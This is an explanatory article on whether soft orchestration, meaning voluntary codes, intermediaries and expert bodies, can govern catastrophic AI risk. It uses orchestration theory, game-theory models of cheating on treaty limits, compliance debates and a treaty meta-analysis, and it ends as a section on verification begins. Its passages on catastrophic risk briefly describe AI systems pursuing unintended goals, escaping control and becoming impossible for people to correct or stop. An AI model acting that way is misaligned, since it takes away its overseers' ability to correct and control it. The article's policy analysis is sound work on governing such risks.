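# Can soft orchestration govern catastrophic AI risks that need verification and enforcement?

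## What orchestration is and why its use for catastrophic AI risk is disputed

In political science, orchestration means governing through willing helpers. A lead body without the power to command gives money, advice or its endorsement to organisations that already share its aims, and relies on them to influence the states or firms whose conduct it hopes to change. International organisations often use this method because their member states tend to give them ambitious tasks but little authority. Much of the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) also works this way, through voluntary codes of conduct for companies, expert reports, summits and shared standards.

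The use of orchestration to govern catastrophic AI risks is disputed. For these risks, several groups of researchers propose limits on the computing power and research that go into the most advanced AI, inspectors to check that states comply, and penalties for states that do not. An orchestrator cannot impose any of these measures by itself. Defenders of soft methods answer that nobody else can currently impose them either, and that soft methods may be the way to change that.

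### From orchestrator to target

The theory of orchestration comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl. They began by asking whether intergovernmental organisations can affect the world when they lack the authority and resources that governing normally takes, a puzzle they describe in *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of their book on the subject. In their answer, an orchestrator enlists an intermediary, which works on a target.

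*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as enlisting intermediaries "on a voluntary basis" to pursue a goal they share with the orchestrator. The orchestrator therefore starts by looking for a third party whose aims are close enough to its own, then offers it support. Material support, such as funding, helps the intermediary operate. What the theory calls ideational support, meaning guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, raises the intermediary's standing with the targets. The orchestrator can attach conditions to its support, which gives it modest leverage over what the intermediary does. But an intermediary that loses interest can leave or make a show of effort, and the orchestrator can only try to persuade it to do otherwise.

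Abbott and colleagues give the World Health Organization as an example. Some member states wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting outbreaks of infectious disease, but the rise of the internet allowed the organisation to support new networks that spread outbreak information without waiting for governments. By the time states took notice, the networks had proved useful against the SARS epidemic, and the states ratified the arrangement.

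AI governance has similar chains. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, traces one that began with voluntary commitments the White House obtained from leading developers in 2023. The G7 group of rich democracies built its Hiroshima code of conduct on them later that year, and 49 further governments joined a group of supporters. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, finished designing a system through which companies report how they apply the code. In orchestration theory, the G7 is the orchestrator, the OECD the intermediary and the developers the targets. Because the code is voluntary, no one in this chain can order a developer to stop training a model.

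Two distinctions place orchestration among other ways of governing. A governor may deal with its targets directly or through somebody else, and it may have hard control or only soft influence. *Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of the same book, combines the two distinctions into four modes:

| | Hard (control) | Soft (influence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Hierarchy: binding rules for the target | Collaboration with the target |
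| **Indirect** | Delegation to an agent | Orchestration of an intermediary |

A treaty that capped AI training and set up an inspectorate would fall in both cells of the hard column, because the cap would bind states directly and the inspectorate would act on authority the states had delegated to it. This is roughly the nuclear model, in which the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the job of verifying compliance.

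### Unwilling agents and incapable intermediaries

Delegation is the natural alternative to orchestration, since both work through third parties. They differ in that a governor that delegates, called the principal, grants authority to an agent on conditions and can rescind it. The principal can therefore choose an agent for its competence and control it through contracts, monitoring and the threat of dismissal. The risk is that the agent is capable but unwilling to do what the principal wants. Abbott and colleagues give the example of cities that contracted out their water supply from the 1980s on. Many of the private suppliers persistently underspent on maintenance, and many cities took the service back.

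An orchestrator lacks hard control, so it must choose partners for their goals and accept whatever competence they have. The danger is that an intermediary will be willing but incapable. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation found their keenest partners in multi-ethnic organisations run by people untainted by the conflict. The same qualities that made these organisations good partners left them with almost no standing in either community. The donors could have raised that standing by urging them to take sides, but this would have defeated the goal of reconciliation.

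Both failures are easy to imagine in AI. An international inspectorate might have the staff and legal powers it needs but still treat a powerful member leniently. A national safety institute might be fully committed to testing dangerous models but have no way to gain access to a laboratory that refuses it.

The two modes are less distinct in practice than on the grid. Governments formally empower central banks and then have to coax them. In the theorists' own example, IAEA inspections are acceptable only if no state seems to control the agency tightly. Even a regime with binding limits would therefore need an inspectorate with some of an intermediary's independence.

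### What decides the choice

Abbott and colleagues tie the choice between delegation and orchestration to the governor, the supply of third parties and the task.

A national government with lawmaking and enforcement powers can delegate, but an international organisation with a narrow mandate, little money and watchful members usually cannot. Veto players, meaning actors whose consent a decision requires, also favour the use of orchestration. A formal grant of authority attracts their attention and often needs their approval, which American presidents have trouble getting from the Senate for treaties, while orchestration can be well under way before anyone votes on it. Authoritarian governments would often rather give up a goal than loosen their control over the means, which is a difficulty when China is one of the two main parties to the problem. Governors tend to delegate when they want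 credit for the outcome and to orchestrate when they want to be able to deny responsibility. They are also more willing to accept the burdens of hard control when they care a great deal about the result.

For catastrophic AI risk, these conditions conflict. No international body has the authority to limit AI development worldwide, and many veto players could block a treaty to create one. Both facts favour orchestration. But few goals could matter more than avoiding a catastrophe, and that importance favours delegation. The theory therefore explains well why governments use soft methods here, but this doesn't show that the methods will be enough.

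The supply of intermediaries matters because a governor with many candidates can replace an agent that shirks or find a willing partner. Scarcity weakens both delegation and orchestration, but it weakens delegation more, since a principal with only one possible agent cannot credibly threaten to dismiss it. For this reason, governments seldom cancel weapons contracts, even when the weapons are late and costly, and they end up relying on persuasion although they have formally delegated the work. Kerry and colleagues observe that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the leading AI models. A state that depends on those companies may have less control over them than its legal authority suggests.

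The type of task is the factor most directly relevant to the dispute. Abbott and colleagues write that orchestration tends to fail where intermediaries must run a high risk of significant losses on the orchestrator's behalf, because they have little reason to accept such work voluntarily. One of their cases is the condottieri, the hired commanders of Renaissance Italy, whose employers could not make them fight battles that threatened their lives and livelihoods. Another is early modern tax collection by unpaid local notables, who collected taxes tolerably well from everyone else but not from themselves.

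The tax collectors are the closer parallel to AI. Read literally, the proposition concerns losses to intermediaries, whereas the losses from a strict limit on AI would fall mainly on its targets, the developers and the states that host them. Critics who cite the proposition against soft AI governance are therefore extending it. But AI companies are often both targets and intermediaries, because they help draw up the codes and standards meant to govern them, and to that extent the extension is fair.

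However, the theorists also argue that unless delegation is a viable alternative, orchestration should be compared with "the absence of governance". By that standard, even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best mode of governance available. They also warn of "whitewashing", in which willing but useless intermediaries allow everyone to feign governance where there is effectively none.

### Why some AI risks seem to require limits on rivals

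Catastrophic AI risk usually refers to two dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. The other is misuse that causes mass casualties, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists both alongside many other concerns, including disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and unemployment.

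Catastrophic AI risks differ from most of that list because a country can do less about them alone. A ban on discriminatory hiring tools protects a country's citizens whatever its neighbours do. But a government that halts dangerous AI research at home remains exposed to an accident or attack that starts abroad, and it gives up economic and military advantages that a rival may gain. Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too.

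Sources disagree about how widely governments share this concern. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance* that AI lacked the agreement on existential danger that had helped to build nuclear institutions. That judgement is now somewhat dated. By September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting of the American and Chinese presidents. Discussing AI is still some way from agreeing to limit it, and Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, summed up the meeting's results as a two-month extension of the trade truce and "warm words".

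### The case for binding rules and the case against waiting for them

Critics object that orchestration relies on voluntary participation, and the developers and states most in need of restraint are likely to be the least willing to take part. They can stay out, or join and ignore their commitments. In many fields that would be tolerable, because a code achieves most of its benefit if most firms follow it. But a single unrestrained developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so orchestration can fail completely even when participation is high. Critics therefore call for obligations that bind unwilling parties, inspections that do not rely on those parties' word, and penalties large enough to change their decisions.

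Such proposals go back at least to 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four possible kinds of institution, including an Advanced AI Governance Agency with rulemaking and enforcement functions.

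*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) then proposed a much more detailed and more drastic scheme. This draft treaty sets thresholds for training compute, the processing power used to train a model, and exempts runs below the lower threshold from approval and monitoring. Coalition governments would locate AI chips through their intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Enforcement ranges from export controls, sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a superintelligence project if necessary. Limits on compute would not be enough, since better data and algorithms could still advance AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines the draft's other main element, restrictions on research, and how a verification authority with its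 own inspectors could check them.

Others want binding constraints but don't go so far. Wagman asks for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between Washington and Beijing. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the American, Chinese and other researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat verification as a way for the two countries to agree on more.

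Defenders of the soft approach reply that an institution cannot govern states with powers they refuse to grant it. Roberts and colleagues think an "IAEA for AI" would not work as intended. They argue that AI policy has no settled boundaries and that the technology lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. A central agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Roberts and colleagues would instead strengthen the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, and align it around goals from an expert body. The OECD could fill that role for a time, using indicators, rankings and the peer pressure these create.

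Kerry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that central control is premature, and that a network of many forums can adapt as fast as the technology changes and survive the failure of any one part. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, are more ambivalent about centralisation but think it poses a dilemma. A central body will probably have to restrict its membership to have enforcement power, or give up that power to get wide participation.

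The two camps seem to contradict each other on physical bottlenecks, but much of the conflict is about scope. The 2025 draft treaty calls its restrictions practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and advanced work requires thousands of them. Roberts and colleagues are discussing all of AI policy, including bias and economic disruption, which cannot be governed by controlling any single input. For a narrow limit on the largest training runs, the treaty's drafters have the better argument, although by also restricting research they concede that chips are only part of the problem.

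The defenders also concede some limits. Roberts and colleagues grant that participants in a regime complex may shirk or renege, as governments and companies have done with climate pledges. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only limited opportunities for it between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN. Networks are therefore weakest between the rivals whose restraint the objection is about. Kerry and colleagues also write that guardrails on military AI cannot win a broader consensus unless the United States and China agree.

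The remaining comparison, between orchestration and no governance, is valid only while delegation is out of reach. Recent events in arms control offer some evidence that it is. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House judges in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers. It also finds that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, with modest results outside the traditional formats. If Martin and Kelly are right about the two states' interests, a binding bargain is possible in principle, but the states may still be unwilling to admit inspectors.

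The comparison also wrongly treats the availability of binding rules as fixed, when soft governance might make them either more or less likely. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution that survives despite being ineffective can block better efforts. A soft lead body that took up governments' attention while changing little could do the same, and would then be worse than having no such body.

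### Final regime, stage or complement

"Soft governance can handle catastrophic AI risk" may mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that orchestration can be the final regime. Kerry and colleagues come closest to this when they write that networked governance will remain the "singular form" of international cooperation able to keep pace with AI, but they are writing about AI governance in general, not capability limits. The objection applies fully to this version, because soft inducements would have to make states and firms give up things they badly want. The OECD's 2019 AI principles spread to 44 countries and influenced a G20 declaration, but this does little to answer the objection, since Roberts and colleagues consider such high-level principles vague enough to accommodate opposed ideologies.

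Another view is that orchestration is a stage on the way to binding rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) make this case most fully in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*. They call law hard when its obligations are binding, its terms are precise or can be made precise, and a third party has authority to interpret and enforce it. Law is soft to the degree that it lacks any of these. In their view, violations of AI rules would be hard to detect and the temptation to cheat would be strong, which favors hard law. But the subject is new, states guard their information, and there is no consensus for a powerful agency. They therefore propose starting with an informal international body that issues recommendations, guidelines and standards, and letting it gain authority as agreement grows. In the long run, they say, powerful collective oversight and enforcement will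 "probably be indispensable".

Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore share the goal of binding rules with many of the critics, but disagree about what should come first. Their claim can be true even if orchestration never restrains a reluctant developer, provided that, before the danger arrives, it produces knowledge, trust or institutions from which binding rules can develop. Their own precedents did not all develop this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the World Trade Organization, while the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors coordinate their standards, has succeeded while remaining informal.

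Orchestration can also complement binding rules for as long as they last. A treaty might limit a few dangerous activities while softer bodies assess the science, write technical standards and draw in states that have not joined. Erdélyi and Goldsmith mention an example from chemical and biological weapons, where the informal Australia Group operates alongside the formal Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Carnegie Endowment expects a mixture for AI too, with non-binding agreements first and some commitments perhaps becoming international law later, but it worries that a regime complex has no one to coordinate its parts. An orchestrator could do that. This is the easiest of the three claims to defend, largely because it does not rely on orchestration for the hardest part, which is getting rivals to accept the binding rules.

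## Why costly limits are thought to need enforcement

Two governments may both prefer that nobody races to build dangerous AI, yet each may most prefer to race in secret while the other holds back. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, a repeated version of this game has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Repetition gives states a reason to cooperate, because a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. The case for enforcing limits on AI is that this loss may be too small or uncertain to outweigh the gain from cheating.

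### When cheating pays

Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI development, and each counts its gains year by year.

- T is what a state gets in a year when it cheats and the other keeps the limit.
- R is what each state gets in a year of mutual restraint.
- P is what each gets in a year when both race.
- d, the discount factor, is what one unit of benefit next year is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1.
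- q is the chance, each year, that the other state detects the cheating.
- S is a one-off penalty that the cheat pays on detection.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best when it cheats while the other keeps the limit (T), less well when both keep it (R), and worse still when both cheat (P). A state that keeps the limit while the other cheats does worst of all, but its payoff doesn't affect the other's decision to cheat.

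A state that keeps the limit gets R every year. Today, that stream is worth R + d·R + d²·R + … = R/(1−d).

Now let V be the value of starting to cheat. The cheat gets T this year. With probability q the other state catches it, so that next year it pays S and both states begin to race for good, which is worth P/(1−d) from then on. With probability 1−q it escapes, and next year it faces the same prospect again, worth V. Therefore:

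V = T + d·[q·(P/(1−d) − S) + (1−q)·V]

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R/(1−d) ≥ V. Solving the equation for V and putting the result into this condition gives:

d·q·[(R−P)/(1−d) + S] ≥ T−R

The right-hand side is what a year of undetected cheating adds. On the left is the cost of getting caught: the cheat pays the penalty and also loses, in every later year, the difference between restraint and racing. The factors d and q shrink that cost because it comes later and may not come at all. Multiplying both sides by 1−d gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

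d·q·[(R−P)+(1−d)·S] ≥ (1−d)·(T−R)

Some illustrative numbers show how the condition behaves. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the yearly chance of detection has to reach the following levels before restraint pays:

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Penalty (S) | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1 (mild peer pressure) | 0.90 |
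| 20 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

When cheating is worth 5, the states need neither an inspectorate nor sanctions. A one-in-nine chance of discovery each year is enough to deter cheating, because discovery ends an arrangement that both value. When cheating is worth 20, discovery has to be almost certain every year, and mild peer pressure barely helps. When it is worth 30, even certain detection doesn't deter it, because the cheat gains 27 more than from restraint and loses only 18, in today's terms, when cooperation ends. A penalty of 10 would just close the gap if detection were certain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 40.

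The discount factor matters as much as the payoffs. If leaders believe the race will be over within a few years, they give little weight to the benefits of later cooperation. With d at 0.5 instead of 0.9, even with the modest temptation of 5, cooperation holds only if violations are certain to be detected.

The model assumes that a state that cheats will continue until it is caught, and that both sides then race forever. Game theorists call this response the grim strategy. It is the harshest punishment two states can inflict just by ending their cooperation, so a milder response would need better detection or a larger penalty to deter cheating. The model also assumes there are no false alarms. In practice a state may wrongly suspect its rival, and ending all cooperation at the first suspicion would then destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Finally, the model assumes that the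 honest state can rejoin the race on equal terms, which would be untrue if the cheating state had gained a decisive lead before it was caught.

### How temptation grows with the limit

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a similar model to connect punishment with what they call the depth of cooperation. A treaty is deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and shallow if it only records what they already intended to do.

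Their example is about tariffs. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each would benefit if both lowered them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each state must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods if the other cheats. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 percent. Both states would gain from a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to make it.

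If the same relationship holds for AI, a promise to publish safety policies needs little enforcement, whereas a cap that keeps a leading developer from building its next model needs a great deal. Downs and colleagues point out that the punishment must be at least as large as the violator's gain, which may be much more or much less than the harm to the other party. A proportionate or fair response can therefore be too weak to deter violations.

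Enforcement does not require a world authority. A state that resumes racing after another state's breach enforces the agreement by withholding the benefit of its own restraint. Downs and colleagues list other decentralised punishments, such as linking one issue to another or imposing trade measures unilaterally, and suspect that decentralised schemes often work best. An orchestrator's lack of coercive power is therefore a weaker objection, provided somebody else is able and willing to punish breaches. The orchestrator might raise q by exposing breaches, but it can do little about S on its own.

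States may also dislike large penalties. Leaders who sign trade agreements know they may one day want to protect a domestic industry. Downs and colleagues argue that these leaders therefore set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow some when the political need is great. A government unsure whether it will need advanced AI in a future crisis would have a similar reason to keep an AI treaty's penalties modest.

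### When trust is enough

The examples so far assume that a state would rather win the race than share in restraint. If it prefers shared restraint, T is smaller than R, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes negative, and restraint is in its interest even without a penalty. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other is racing.

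Information and trust can solve an assurance game, but each state may need to be very confident that its rival will hold back. Suppose a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice if the state thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If falling behind is a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, the state must be at least 90 percent sure. In both cases, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but in the second case both may race anyway, and statements of good intentions would probably not stop them. They might need inspections as thorough as those in an arms treaty, although they would not need sanctions.

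Verification and enforcement therefore solve different problems. Wagman's condition, that each side must be sufficiently confident that the other is constrained, applies in both games. That confidence is enough for restraint in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a state with proof that the other side is holding back can gain by cheating, so each side also needs a reason to fear the consequences of being caught.

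Soft governance is most likely to work in assurance games, where each state prefers to cooperate if the others do, or where states only need to settle on a common practice. Downs and colleagues distinguish this second kind, coordination games, from "mixed-motive" games, in which a state has much to gain by exploiting the others. A shared format for reporting AI accidents is mostly a coordination problem, but a cap on training compute is a mixed-motive game if a state can gain by secretly exceeding it. The same two governments can face both problems at once, which is one reason success with reporting rules is weak evidence that soft governance would work for caps.

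The dispute centers on which game describes the race for frontier AI, and supporters of enforcement accept that the same question is central to regulation in general. Downs and colleagues write that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas matter much less in regulation than game theorists assume. They add that this is hard to settle, because nobody can directly observe how a state values different outcomes. Martin and Kelly claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China, but this does not show which game the two countries are in. Restraint can be rational in an assurance game, and also in a prisoner's dilemma if detection and penalties are strong enough.

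### How fear of losing control changes the payoffs

The payoffs depend partly on what leaders believe about the technology. A state that expects to control whatever it builds sees a secret lead in AI as an advantage over its rival. Winning the race looks less attractive if the state thinks the system might escape control, because the winner would suffer too.

Suppose that, in the earlier case where cheating is worth 20, losing control of AI would be a loss of 100 for each state. If leaders think each year of racing carries a 5 percent chance of this, the expected value of cheating falls from 20 to 15, and that of mutual racing falls from 1 to −4. States then have less to gain by cheating, and a return to racing is a harsher punishment. With no penalty, the chance of detection needed to make restraint the better choice drops from 0.94 to 0.19. If leaders put the yearly risk above 17 percent,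 cheating is worth less than mutual restraint.

Defenders of soft governance can use this calculation to argue, plausibly, that an expert body could make a limit easier to sustain by persuading both governments that a risk is serious, even if it had no power to punish. Downs and colleagues would not rule this out. They write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But they doubt that policymakers know how to produce such changes on purpose, and they think governments understand the effects of enforcement much better, if still crudely.

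The mechanism also requires both governments to hold the belief, and each to have grounds to think that the other holds it. If only Washington fears losing control, Beijing's temptation remains at 20. Leaders may also accept that AI is dangerous but consider their own engineers more careful than their rival's, in which case the danger becomes a reason to develop the technology first.

Companies also have an incentive to take the risk, because a developer that gains a lead keeps much of the profit, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This incentive remains even if its managers sincerely believe in the danger. States face a similar incentive when the danger is misuse by third parties. A government that expects to keep a dangerous model secure may see little risk to itself in building one, even if it worries about what terrorists could do with someone else's.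 Fear of losing control is therefore more likely than fear of misuse to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### The dispute over why states comply

Since the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists have disagreed about how often states want to break their agreements. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply. They think nobody could prove this. Measuring Iraq's record, for example, would mean weighing its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find their assumption more useful for improving compliance than the rival assumption that states keep their word only while it suits them.

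Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why it is plausible that states tend to comply with treaties. Governments lack the resources to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so officials follow the established rule unless something important changes. States do not have to sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and during long negotiations they may come to see those interests differently. Most also accept that the law obliges them to comply. Chayes and Chayes illustrate the effect of legal obligation with the treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences. A new Soviet defence system that breached the treaty would have provoked a hostile American reaction across the whole relationship, whereas the same system would have drawn only a limited response if there had been no treaty.

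In the model's terms, that treaty raised the penalty S without creating a body to administer it. This supports binding law even where there is no court or police force. It supports soft commitments less well, since breaking a voluntary pledge would probably cause less outrage.

On this view, most breaches are unintended and happen because the treaty's text is ambiguous, a state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change in ways the state cannot control. The remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency, all of which an orchestrator can supply or encourage. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom use sanctions because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

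Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance, given the interests it protects. For an AI limit, that level would be close to perfect, since a single violator might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Downs and colleagues, who call this approach the "managerial school", accept that compliance is generally good but deny that this tells us much about enforcement. They imagine a school district that has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent, yet whose players make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect one another to break. A record of high compliance with little enforcement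 may therefore mean only that the rules required little. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

Arms control during the Cold War fits the pattern quite well. The interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly existing levels and let those on submarines increase. The later SALT II treaty would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. However, the protocol also contained trade measures against states outside it.

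Two agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the view that costly limits need enforcement. One eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the other, the first START treaty, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but suggest that these may be less deep than they look, because the Soviet system whose behaviour they were meant to change soon ceased to exist. That caution is fair for START but less convincing for the missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987. Agreements can also be enforced without formal provisions. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped to sustain some of the American and Soviet agreements.

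Their best evidence comes from cases where governments tried to limit something they themselves wanted. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as unusually ambitious, suffered serious violations. It capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Ambiguity in the treaty could not explain these differences. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

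Both schools cite the successful control of oil pollution from tankers as support for their view. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring ballast tanks that kept oil and water apart, and almost all owners installed them despite the expense. The managerial school credits transparency, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the right tanks. Downs and colleagues answer that port authorities could also detain ships without the proper certificate, which cost the operator around $20,000 a day. The new rule improved detection and raised the penalty at the same time, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

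Trade is the clearest example Downs and colleagues give of rules that became both stricter and better enforced. As governments removed more trade barriers, they also replaced an enforcement procedure that any accused state could block. The new procedure authorised retaliation almost automatically. Downs and colleagues doubt that members would have accepted such deep cuts without this protection against cheating. This history is consistent with their theory, but it also suggests that an institution can start with weak enforcement and strengthen it later.

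They offer most of these cases as counterexamples to the managerial school and do not claim that the cases are typical. The cases show that deliberate cheating happens when restraint is costly, but not that every serious breach is deliberate. An AI treaty would need to draw on both schools. If its rules did not make clear which training runs counted towards a limit, an honest mistake could look like cheating, and states could hardly punish deliberate violations without also punishing honest mistakes.

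An agreement's depth is also separate from its legal form. Kalfagianni and Young (2022) note in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* that governments sometimes have to choose between a binding agreement with weak provisions and a stronger informal one that avoids the politics of ratification. A soft commitment to a strict AI limit is therefore conceivable, but as in the model, each side would gain more by breaking a stricter limit.

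### What a review of 53 treaties found

Individual cases can easily be chosen to suit an argument, but in 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that his team had reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

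In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, either because they did not work or because researchers had not studied them rigorously enough to tell. In these less successful fields, the team compared mechanisms for complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results.

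This finding appears to support the critics of soft governance strongly, but it rests on very few treaties. It agrees with the model, in which a higher chance of detection achieves nothing if nobody reacts. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental ones had enforcement mechanisms. None of the other 28 treaties did. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore seems to depend on two environmental treaties, and the review could not compare security treaties with and without enforcement.

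The comparison was most even for trade and finance treaties, which Poirier told Nautilus worked with or without enforcement. A supporter of Downs and colleagues could reply that trading partners can retaliate whether or not a treaty mentions sanctions. That may be right, in which case the review measured written mechanisms, while the theory is about how much a violator expects to lose.

Selection also affects the results. States choose which treaties to join and what to put in them. When Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) wrote the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, they expected to find no randomised trials because randomly assigning treaties to countries is not politically feasible. States willing to accept sanctions may already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. If governments instead reserve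 sanctions for the hardest problems, enforcement would look less effective than it is. The averages cannot separate these possibilities.

The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are probably the closest precedents for an AI limit between the United States and China. Smaller groups did tend to produce better results, as Downs and colleagues would expect, since a few like-minded states can agree to more than a group of a hundred can. But a small group is an advantage for an AI agreement only if it includes the main rivals.

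One finding supports soft methods. Studies that measured a treaty's effects around signing found larger effects than studies that measured them at ratification or after the treaty came into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that treaties work mainly through socialisation, in which officials adopt new norms as they negotiate, and less through the legal obligations that follow. Chayes and Chayes similarly describe negotiation as a process in which states learn what their interests are. If the socialisation account is correct, a forum that brings governments together could achieve much of what a treaty does without waiting for ratification.

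Another possible explanation for early effects is strategic. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between richer and poorer countries, found that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing but before ratification. It argues that a state can change its policies early to win over groups in the partner country whose support it needs for the agreement to take effect. The state then makes the early change to secure a benefit that the partner can still withhold, which is closer to enforcement than to socialisation.

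The difference between the two explanations matters for AI because an AI limit would have to hold for years after it was signed, and the gain from breaking it could grow as the technology improved. New norms might outlast the negotiations that produced them, but a state that changes its policy to secure a benefit may change it back once it has the benefit.

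## What verifying an AI limit involves, and how much can be voluntary

A state's chance of getting away with breaking an AI limit depends on a series of steps. The parties define the quantity they are limiting and declare the chips and data centres they own. Monitors check the declarations and look for undeclared sites. Someone then has to judge the evidence and trigger a response. A body without powers can help at every step, but at several of them it can do only what the parties allow.

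Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the technical problem into checking whether the declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and checking whether there are undeclared uses. They point out that a rational violator will go wherever the checks are weakest, so a regime's chance of catching a breach is roughly that of its weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore does little good if a state can run a forbidden project elsewhere.

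### Choosing what to limit

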